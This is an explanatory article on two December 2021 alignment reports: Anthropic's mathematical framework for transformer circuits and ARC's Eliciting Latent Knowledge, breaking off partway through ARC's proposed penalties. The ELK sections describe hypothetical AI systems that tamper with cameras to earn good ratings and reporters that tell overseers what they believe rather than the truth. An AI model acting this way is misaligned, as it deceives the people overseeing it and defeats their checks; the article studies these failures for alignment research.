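# Transformer Circuits and Eliciting Latent Knowledge: two AI alignment reports of December 2021

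## Language models, interpretability and alignment theory at the end of 2021

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of the difficulty comes from how neural networks are built. A training algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs score well, and nobody writes or even sees the procedure that the finished weights carry out. In December 2021, two organisations, both less than a year old, published long reports on this problem. Transformer Circuits describes an attempt to recover the procedure from the weights. Eliciting Latent Knowledge is about how to train a model to give honest answers about what it has worked out, even when nobody can check them.

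In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a model that predicts what cameras will show, and asked how to get it to report facts that it uses in making the prediction but that the cameras do not reveal. The report is dated only "December 2021", but the index page *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* on the forum LessWrong dates the announcement to 14 December. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published on 22 December, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) asked whether one could reverse-engineer a language model, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They started with the smallest models that seemed worth studying.

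Elhage and his co-authors worked at Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI employees had founded at the beginning of 2021. In its funding announcement that May, Anthropic (2021) called itself an AI safety and research company and reported raising $124 million. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led it, and Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) counted about a dozen other OpenAI research alumni who had reportedly joined them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was much smaller. Paul Christiano, who had also left OpenAI that January, introduced it in April as a non-profit with himself as the only member. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) said he was now working on it full-time. When ARC published its hiring notice, *ARC is hiring*, after the report, it had two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and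 an office in Berkeley. The two groups knew each other's work, and the Anthropic paper thanks Christiano in its acknowledgements.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. For example, a sensible continuation of "Ms Potts sang, then Ms" is "Potts". Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. GPT-3 and its relatives use the decoder-only form, in which each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps of a transformer's computation in the way that Elhage and colleagues made common.

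First, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose it produces six here: "Ms", "Potts", "sang", the comma, "then" and "Ms" again. Real tokenizers don't always split text this neatly. Elhage and colleagues mention that "Ralph" can be a single token when it follows a space but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph. The vocabulary they used had about 50,000 tokens.

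The model then looks up each token's embedding in a learned table. The embedding is a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and as many as tens of thousands in a large one. The two copies of "Ms" get the same vector from this table, so the model also needs information about position, which different designs supply in different ways.

From here on, each of the six positions has one running vector. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Engineers call this addition a residual connection and the running sum the residual stream. A layer can only add to the stream, so to remove something an earlier layer put there, it has to add the negative.

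Layers come in two sorts, and they alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads that work side by side. Here is what one head does at the sixth token, the second "Ms":

1. It multiplies the vector at that position by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at positions one to six by a second matrix to get a key for each.
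2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and divides by a constant, which leaves one score per position.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one.
4. It multiplies each position's vector by a third matrix to get a value, averages the values using the weights, passes the average through a fourth matrix, and adds the outcome to the residual stream at position six.

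If nearly all the weight falls on "Potts", nearly all the information that arrives at the sixth position is about "Potts". A head can pick out that token, the one that came after the previous "Ms", through a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues named the induction head, which needs two layers.

The other sort is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, typically to four times its length. A fixed nonlinear function then acts on each entry independently, roughly by letting positive numbers through and squashing negative ones towards zero, and a second matrix shrinks the result back to the original length. Each entry after the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. Ferrando and colleagues relay a useful picture in which each neuron pairs a pattern detector with a vector that the layer adds in proportion to how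 strongly the pattern is present. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5 for "Potts", 3 for "Smith" and 0 for "then", the probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and under 1%. To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again. In training, an algorithm slightly adjusts all the matrices at once so that the token that came next in some human-written text gets a higher probability.

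The final vector is the sum of the embedding and whatever each head and each MLP layer added, and unembedding is a matrix multiplication. So, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the logit for "Potts" is also a sum, and one can calculate how much of it came directly from any given head. What that head added still depends on the layers before it, and that dependence is harder to work out.

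### Interpretability before the two reports

The closest precedent for Anthropic's project was the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill that opened with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The series studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, by going through its neurons and working out what each responded to and how it connected to the others. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, later led the transformer work at Anthropic.

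*Zoom In* made three claims, which it called speculative. The first was that networks contain features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations that track something a person can name. The second was that the weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that carry out recognisable algorithms. The third was that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. The third rested only on anecdotes about a few low-level features. The first two had much better support, at least in the cases chosen for study.

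Olah and colleagues' best case was a family of neurons that detect curves. Images they optimised to excite one of these neurons were full of curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited it, its activation gradually fell and the neuron tuned to the next angle became active. The weights also fit this interpretation, since connections from earlier, cruder curve detectors were positive along the curve and negative or near zero around it. They then set the weights by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and got detectors that behaved much like the trained ones, which would be hard to do if the account were merely plausible. They gave this kind of test as the reason for studying something so small, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

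They also found that some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which has been a problem for the field ever since. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another detected cars quite cleanly, from windows above wheels, but the next layer spread that feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so a network can represent extra features with little interference, provided that they seldom occur together. This makes the network harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

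Researchers had also looked inside language models, though with other aims. Many studied BERT, a transformer trained to fill in blanked-out words. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined which tokens its attention heads focused on. Some heads attended to a token at a fixed offset or to punctuation-like marker tokens. Others attended, with high accuracy, from verbs to their direct objects, from nouns to their determiners, or from one mention of a person or thing to another. Attention weights show which tokens a head draws from, but not what information it moves. A head with nothing to contribute often attends mostly to a default token with a tiny value vector, so the large weight has almost no effect on the head's output.

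Probes were the other main tool. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact off a model's activations. To test whether a layer encodes parts of speech, for example, a researcher can run many sentences through the model, save the layer's vector at each word, and label each word's part of speech. The researcher then trains the classifier on some of these pairs and tests it on the rest. If it does well, a simple function can extract the information from the layer, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A second limitation, described in a course text from the Bau Lab, is that someone has to choose the labels in advance. This matters little for parts of speech, but it becomes an obstacle when no person can label the fact of interest, which is roughly where ARC's problem starts.

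The logit lens needs no labels. In 2020 a LessWrong user called nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network, as though it were the final layer. This often gave a reasonable early guess at the next token. After "an aut", in a sentence about GPT-3, the method gave "oreceptor" at intermediate layers and "oregressive" at later ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions on other models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Where it does work, it shows how the guess changes from layer to layer but not what causes the change.

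By late 2021 researchers had good descriptions of parts of transformer language models, but for no such model did they have what Elhage and colleagues call an "end-to-end mechanistic account", one that runs from the input tokens through the weights to the logits. The methods used on InceptionV1 did not carry over directly, because vision networks of that kind have nothing like an attention head. Researchers also could not study the residual stream entry by entry, as they would study neurons. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual entries need not mean anything. The MLP neurons should have been easier to study, but Elhage and colleagues made little progress with them. They therefore left MLP layers out of most of the paper, and called this a major weakness of the work.

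### The worry behind ARC's report

ARC began with the training signal. A common way to make a model useful is to train it towards outputs that people rate highly, but people can only rate what they can see. A program with a flaw that the reviewer misses gets the same rating as a sound one, or a better rating if it looks a little neater. This may cause only modest harm while the model is weaker than its reviewers. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with later systems that can find plans too complicated for anyone to follow. People would then have to judge a plan by its apparent results, which can look good on camera because the plan involves tampering with the camera.

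A model that correctly predicts what a doctored camera will show must have taken the doctoring into account somewhere in its computation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this latent knowledge. Asking the model may not reveal it, because the model's answers need training too, and the same people supply the training labels. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains the difficulty with two policies a model might learn: telling the truth, which ARC calls the direct translator, and saying what the questioner thinks is true, which ARC calls the human simulator. Both policies give the same answer and earn the same reward whenever the questioner is right, but the human simulator earns more when the questioner is wrong. ARC's announcement of its report, *ARC's first technical report*, identifies the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core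 of the problem.

Alignment researchers already had proposals for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them, in the hope that a flaw is easier to recognise once an opponent has pointed it out. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for copies of a model to answer, the model learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Christiano had spent some time on possible obstacles to both. Eliciting Latent Knowledge argues that a gap would remain even if such methods worked as well as anyone hopes.

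### Measurement and counterexample

The two reports rest on very different kinds of evidence. Anthropic's team examined actual models, which were tiny and mostly attention-only, with at most two layers. These models were trained on real text, and claims about them could be tested and shown to be false. A researcher can switch off a head and see whether the predictions get worse, or feed the model random tokens and check whether a supposed mechanism still operates. It is unclear how well the findings apply to larger models, since a two-layer model without MLP layers lacks most of what GPT-3 contains. Elhage and colleagues reported that they already saw similar heads in large models, but that they were a very long way from fully reverse-engineering one.

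The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated training strategies without running experiments. Its researchers would propose a strategy, then try to describe a plausible situation in which a model trained that way gives a plainly false answer despite having the information to give a true one. If they found one, they rejected the strategy. According to ARC's hiring notice, they could "virtually always" dismiss an idea like this with pen and paper. The situation did not have to be likely, and *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's call for outside solutions, says that such cases "may or may not come up in practice".

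A counterexample of this sort shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, which is a much weaker result than showing that it would fail on the systems people go on to build. A strategy that nobody has managed to break is also hard to judge, since its critics might not have been imaginative enough. ARC had a defensible, though disputable, reason for accepting these limits. A method that works on today's models might stop working soon after models overtake people in some important domain, perhaps with little warning and little time to find another, and in 2021 there was no such model to test. In the hiring notice, ARC puts the odds that a method good enough for the worst case exists at "perhaps" 50-50.

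## Reverse engineering of one-layer and two-layer transformers

Elhage and colleagues began by rewriting the transformer's arithmetic. Programmers usually write it to run quickly, which tends to hide what each part does. The new form gives the same outputs and would be very slow to run, but it breaks into pieces that a person can study separately. They applied it to attention-only models with zero, one and two layers. Most of these had 12 heads per layer and 64 numbers in each query, key and value, so the residual stream had 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions.

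### The residual stream as a linear channel

Since layers only add to the residual stream, the direct link between any two of them is linear. If an early layer writes its output through a matrix W_out and a later layer reads its input through W_in, the product W_in W_out describes the direct effect of the first on the second, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. If the product is close to zero, the two layers use different directions in the stream, and the early one has almost no direct effect on the later one.

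Attention heads can quite easily avoid interfering with each other, since each one uses only about 64 dimensions of the residual stream. MLP layers crowd the stream much more. Each MLP layer has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so halfway through a 50-layer model, there are 100 times as many neurons in earlier layers as dimensions to carry their output. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by writing roughly the negative of what they read. The crowding also led them to trace information from one end of the model to the other rather than interpret the stream in the middle.

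### Splitting a head in two

In a head's computation, the value and output matrices change the contents of each vector, whereas the averaging mixes positions. The order of these steps therefore makes no difference, and one can merge the two matrices:

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

Here x is the residual stream, with one 768-number vector for each position, and h(x) is what the head adds to it. A is the attention pattern, a square matrix whose entry A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. W_V is the value matrix (64 by 768) and W_O is the output matrix (768 by 64). The tensor product symbol ⊗ means that A acts across positions while W_O W_V acts on each vector separately, and the dot means "applied to". For position i, the formula reduces to h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

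Leaving out a constant, the attention score from position i to position j before the softmax is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, where W_Q is the query matrix, W_K is the key matrix, and ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped.

The four matrices reduce to two products. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, the core of the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and W_OV = W_O W_V, the core of the OV circuit, determines what it moves from there. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, pointed out that doubling W_K and halving W_Q changes nothing, so keys and queries have no meaning on their own. He also noted that every position that attends to a given token gets the same information from it, and only the amount varies.

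The heads in a layer are also independent of each other. Standard code stacks the results of all the heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. But this matrix can be split into one block per head, so the layer's output is the sum of the heads' separate contributions.

### From layers to paths

A transformer with no layers looks up a token's embedding and unembeds it straight away. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix, the whole model is

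T = W_U W_E

A zero-layer transformer has no access to earlier tokens, so it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how likely each token is to follow the current one. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every larger transformer also contains this direct path from token embedding to output, although its other parts model some of the bigram statistics.

With one attention layer, the model is a product of three factors:

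T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

Id is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, and Σ_h means a sum over the heads h. In the middle factor, Id stands for the residual connection. Multiplying out the brackets, as in school algebra, gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

Each term is now a complete path from input tokens to logits. The first is the bigram path, and each of the others goes through one head. Elhage and colleagues call this the path expansion trick.

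The matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E is the head's full OV circuit. It has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry shows how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. The full QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. With about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Nanda for AXRP, worried that multiplying everything out hides the important fact that these enormous tables have to pass through a narrow bottleneck. Nanda guessed that this doesn't matter much, because squeezing a table through a bottleneck mostly adds noise, which the final softmax is good at cleaning up. He acknowledged that the method would miss flaws that a system had deliberately concealed there.

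### What the one-layer models had learned

In a one-layer model, each head connects three tokens: the source token it attends to, the present token, and the token whose probability changes. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can separate the source from the other two. They found skip-trigrams by looking for large entries in the tables. One had "Israel" as the source and "K" as the present token, and raised the probability of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

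Most heads used an enormous share of their capacity for copying. When a head attended to a token, it raised that token's logit, and the QK circuit limited this attention to positions where the token could plausibly come next. Some heads partly specialised in words that the tokenizer sometimes splits, like "Ralph". At the fragment "R", such a head attended back to an earlier, unsplit "Ralph" and raised the logit of "alph".

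Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count copying heads without reading billions of entries. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. When M is an OV circuit and λ is positive, a certain mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture, which is roughly what copying means. A random matrix should have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a surplus of positive ones suggests copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, and inspecting the tables supported this result.

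The test isn't conclusive, as a made-up two-token vocabulary shows. Suppose attending to the first token changes the two logits by −1 and −3, and attending to the second changes them by +2 and +4. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 2, both positive, yet the first token lowers its own logit. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here are each token's effect on its own logit, so positive eigenvalues only guarantee copying on average. Elhage and colleagues tried other definitions, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These led to similar conclusions, but none seemed fully robust to them.

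The tables also explained a kind of mistake that would baffle someone who saw only the model's outputs. A head that helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also help to complete "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.6 when the present token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at", and attending to "keep" adds 5 to the logit for "mind" and 4 to the logit for "bay", each multiplied by the weight.

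| Present token | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| at | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The 2.4 is a large mistake, multiplying the odds of "bay" against an unaffected token by about 11. To remove it, the head would have to stop attending to "keep" from "in", which also loses "in mind", or stop raising "bay", which also loses "at bay". This is because the present token affects only the weight and the predicted token affects only the addition, so one row is always a multiple of the other. Two heads could handle the phrases separately, but then neither would be free for something else. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this type but did not measure how much they hurt the model's performance.

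Elhage and colleagues compared understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. In their view, no algorithmic mystery is left, but the model contains far too much for anyone to hold in their head. Critics on the Alignment Forum later objected that some mystery remains, because a head's attention weights must sum to one. When a head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others, so the effect of a skip-trigram depends on what else is in the text.

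A small example shows that skip-trigrams do not describe one-layer models exactly. Suppose every text starts with "red" or "blue", continues with "cat" or "dog" and then "is", and the right next word is "in" for a red cat or a blue dog and "out" for the other two. No sum of skip-trigrams can get all four right, because the four colour and animal contributions would need a positive total for the first two texts and a negative total for the other two. A one-layer model with two heads can. One head attends to "blue" if it is there and adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to the animal and adds the answer that is right for red. The second head does the same with the colours swapped. Skip-trigrams are still a useful description of one-layer models, and it is unclear how much their inexactness matters in models trained on real text.

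### Composition, and the induction head

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first have added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish Q-, K- and V-composition, according to whether the earlier output affects a later head's queries, keys or values. Nanda gave AXRP the example of "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Suppose earlier parts of a model have added information at "Tower" that it is a landmark in Paris, and at the last "of" that a city should come next. A later head uses Q-composition if the information at "of" affects its query, K-composition if the landmark information affects the key at "Tower", and V-composition if it moves "Paris" rather than just the word "Tower".

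V-composition has a tidy mathematical form. Expanding a two-layer model into paths gives the same terms as before, for the heads of both layers, plus one for every pair of a first-layer head *a* and a second-layer head *b*:

(A^b A^a) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^b W_OV^a W_E)

Such a pair acts like an extra head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for instance, the pair moves information from two tokens back. A model with two layers of 12 heads each has 144 of these pairs. Q- and K-composition are more complicated because they change the attention patterns.

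In the two-layer model that "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" examines most closely, K-composition mattered most, and its main use was the induction head, which Chris Olah had discovered. At each position, a first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token and copies its identity into a spare part of the current position's vector. The second-layer head computes its keys from that spare part. In the previous section's example, "Ms Potts sang, then Ms", its query at position six comes from the second "Ms".

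| Position | Token | Previous token, as copied by the first layer | Matches the query "Ms"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms | (none) | no |
| 2 | Potts | Ms | yes |
| 3 | sang | Potts | no |
| 4 | , | sang | no |
| 5 | then | , | no |
| 6 | Ms | then | no |

The second-layer head therefore attends to position two. Its OV circuit copies, so it raises the logit for the token there, "Potts". When nothing matches, the head attends by default to a token at the start of the text.

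The relevant part of the score that position i gives to position j is t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^b W_OV^a W_E) t_(j−1), where t_i is the token at position i, *a* is the previous-token head and *b* is the induction head. Because the second token has index j−1, the score compares the present token with the one just before position j. The bracketed matrix has to give high scores when these two tokens are the same.

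A one-layer model can't implement this mechanism, because its key at "Potts" depends only on that token and its position. Later work on simpler data fits with this. In *Attention with Markov* (2025), Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Models with two or more layers consistently developed induction heads, but single-layer models did not.

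There is also a simple reason why training would produce such heads. Most next tokens are hard to predict with any confidence, but text often repeats itself. In Nanda's example, a passage of 30 tokens is repeated, and a model that detects the repetition after five tokens can predict the other 25 with almost no difficulty.

### The evidence, and a correction

Elhage and colleagues first noticed the pattern in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where the heads helped complete later mentions of names like "Dursley". One famous paragraph is weak evidence, so they also tested the heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Statistics about which token usually follows another don't help predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current token. This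 rules out the explanation that they had merely memorised common phrases.

A second test examined the induction heads' mechanism. If the account is right, the OV circuit should copy and the K-composition term should match identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Every induction head was at the extreme positive end on both measures. Elhage and colleagues had picked these heads for their large K-composition, but this did not guarantee the result, because a large term could have had negative eigenvalues and the selection did not favour copying in the OV circuit.

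They also wanted to know whether the 144 virtual heads mattered together, even if each one was negligible. No single activation represents these paths, so there was nothing to switch off directly. Their solution was to run the model several times:

1. Run it normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns fixed. Save what each head outputs, but add zeros to the stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits.
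3. Run it once more with the patterns fixed, adding the outputs saved in step 2. Those outputs came from the embeddings alone, so this run includes paths through one head but not through two.

Another round adds paths through two heads, and the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) from one round to the next shows how much each class of path contributes. The virtual heads contributed little, and the individual heads most worth studying were those in the second layer. Fixing the attention patterns keeps the effects of Q- and K-composition in place throughout, so the result doesn't show how important they are.

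One diagram in the paper was wrong. It was meant to show how strongly each second-layer head used the output of each first-layer head, based on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of a product of their matrices. The code moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other to save time. AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but their Frobenius norms can differ, since AB can be zero when BA is not. As a result, the code accidentally measured something very specific to induction heads and filtered out other kinds of composition.

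The original diagram showed significant composition with only one first-layer head, and all of it was K-composition. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so composition in this model is less simple than the paper first claimed. K-composition with the previous-token head is still as important as before. The error affected no other diagram, so the results of the random-token test, the eigenvalue test and the ablation remain valid.

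Nanda told AXRP that the K-composition-only statement was "probably just wrong", and described work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its researchers had found that strict induction, which matches just one token, did not explain the heads in a two-layer model very well. The explanation improved a lot when they allowed matches on several recent tokens, which also requires Q-composition. This makes sense because a repeated "Red cat found in", unlike a repeated "in", probably means that a headline is being repeated. Nanda, who had not checked the results himself, considered the strict circuit correct and important but incomplete.

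### Limits and reception

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this analysis covers little of a real language model. Path expansion can't pass through MLP layers, which hold two-thirds of the weights, because their nonlinear function prevents the product from being expanded. The remaining third is only partly accessible, since many heads interact with MLP layers. The team suspected that superposition was slowing their progress with MLP neurons. They left the evidence about induction heads in larger models to a later paper. They also said that most of the mathematics was not new. Dong and colleagues, for example, had already derived the same expansion into paths while studying what attention networks can express. Elhage and colleagues claimed only the use of this mathematics for reverse engineering as their own.

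Early readers on the alignment forums were enthusiastic, and one commenter thought the paper was easily the best interpretability work on language models so far. Some asked how induction heads might combine to produce the more complicated learning that large models show. Readers struggled with the notation from the start. LessWrong's *Transformer Circuits* index page lists an explanation of the tensor products that Tom Lieberum posted two days after publication, and one from April 2023 in which Felix Hofstätter works through the framework by example.

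Anthropic's team had published its own teaching material in the Transformer Circuits Thread. *Transformer Circuit Videos* is a series of informal talks, which the team asked viewers to take "with a big grain of salt". There are also exercises in which readers write out a head's weights by hand. In one, two previous-token heads devote seven-eighths of their capacity to the token one back and the other eighth to the token two back. In another, readers construct an induction head using arithmetic on positions. One head finds the position of the earlier copy of the current token, and a second attends to that position plus one. The models in the paper couldn't have used this method because their design kept position information out of the residual stream.

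Nanda did a lot to make the paper a standard introduction. He found it "very long and dense and at times confusing", so he recorded *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, three hours of video in which he reads it aloud and comments on it. He had noticed that the people he mentored spent more effort on tensor products, eigenvalues and virtual weights than on the rest of the paper, and he thought none of these essential. In his 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, he calls the paper an "absolute classic" and advises newcomers to study the residual stream, the QK and OV matrices, the skip-trigram errors and induction heads. He also warns them that the paper somewhat overstates how fully anyone can understand even these tiny models.

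## ARC's argument by counterexample and the theory that followed

Christiano and colleagues built their argument around an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for people to follow how they work together, so an AI operates them. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate forecast footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose forecast that model rates highest.

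A plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera can get the same rating. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough system might defeat any number of cameras, and partly because it's a bad sign if people need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

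ARC proposed instead to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on clips simple enough that they could be sure of the answer. ARC hoped it would then keep answering truthfully about clips that nobody can judge.

### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities describing those dependencies. Inference means using some observations to calculate how likely each value of the remaining variables is.

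The two nets may divide the world differently. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and gives the matching human value. The human simulator runs inference in the human net from only the actions and the predicted footage, and gives the answer a person would reach after watching.

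Suppose people label 1,000 clips, all correctly. Both reporters match every label, so the labels don't distinguish them. Now suppose that a fake diamond fooled the labellers in 10 of the clips. The direct translator disagrees with those 10 labels and scores 99%, while the human simulator repeats the mistakes and scores 100%, so training favours the simulator. The simulator gains this advantage only from mistakes that a person watching the clip would predictably make. Random typing errors would lower both reporters' scores by about the same amount.

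For most of their argument, Christiano and colleagues assumed perfect labels. They saw several promising ways to reduce errors, such as penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, or rechecking the few clips that influence the reporter unusually strongly. Even without errors, the two reporters would still score equally well in training.

### The builder and the breaker

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* turns ARC's search for counterexamples into a game between a builder and a breaker, to look for a way to make training favor the good reporter over a bad one. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation that might defeat it, including how the predictor works inside. The builder says which reporter the strategy ought to produce there, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. The builder can still win by showing that the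 situation makes no sense or that training would find the good reporter. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

The failure has to be clear-cut. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair test, but replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years isn't, because people might disagree about whether it is still the same diamond.

One objection is that no real neural network is one big Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agreed that a trained model would be much messier, but replied that the worst-case standard only requires a case to be possible, however unlikely. They also expected a messy predictor to do something like inference in a Bayes net some of the time, and thought it would be "weird" for a method to work on realistic models but fail on this simple one. The first reply depends on whether the worst-case standard is a good one. The last is an intuition that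 could be wrong if real networks share some helpful regularity that an arbitrary Bayes net lacks.

### Better data, and where it runs out

The builder's first idea is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the footage. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits one of them. A viewer who thinks of only three others will miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates the viewer will get the label wrong. But the breaker can describe a better simulator that checks for all hundred flaws. It would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

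The next idea is to improve what people understand. AI assistants could run experiments, explain the results and help the operator devise attacks that an unaided person couldn't. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that methods like debate and amplification would make these assistants honest. The breaker replies that this approach could take too much computation. ARC wanted a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the original model, since developers might otherwise skip it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, might find useful knowledge with much less computation than anything resembling science. Training a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more computation than training one that just predicts the shape. The predictor would then contain knowledge that people could not acquire within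 the computing budget, and a simulator of the best-informed human possible within that budget would pass every test.

So the builder suggests that people adopt the best model gradient descent can find. A speculative method called imitative generalisation searches for the changes to the human Bayes net that would most improve people's predictions. People then use the improved net to label clips.

The chain ends here because the best net might not represent a diamond at all. It may predict the footage very well using variables that correspond to nothing people have a word for, and then nobody knows how to use it to answer the original question. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, an ontology being the set of things a person or model uses to describe the world. A simple example is a predictor that tracks only atoms. They were more worried about messy mismatches, where the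 model's categories are neither larger nor smaller versions of human ones. People could study the new net and perhaps recognise the diamond in it eventually, but they would again need a way to tell a correct translation from one that merely gives believable answers.

### Three penalties

If labels can't separate the reporters, training could select between them based on how they work. The builder adds a penalty to the reporter's training loss, hoping the direct translator will incur a smaller penalty.

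One candidate is to penalise complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor. The penalty therefore favours the direct translator when the predictor is small. As the predictor grows, translation can keep getting more complex while the human model stays the same size, so the penalty can end up favouring the human simulator.

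Christiano and colleagues gave an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. In their version, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move, flicker or collide. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object. If the objects are ten times as large, the patterns take ten times as much space, but the rules people use for how objects behave grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler reporter, so the penalty selects it.

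Another candidate is computation time. The simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But in a net with 10 trillion variables, looking things up may also be slow. The breaker must also assume that the training questions require only easy inference in the human net. Some inference is certainly hard (nobody can deduce a message from a well-encrypted version of it), but such an example would probably be too hard for the translator too. Christiano and colleagues considered this the most promising of their failed proposals so far, since someone might still devise questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator.

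The third penalty is for depending on "downstream" variables, those that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage last, because it must first infer that the robber took the diamond, so an honest reporter should be able to use variables computed earlier. The penalty counts all the computation needed to produce whatever the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own.

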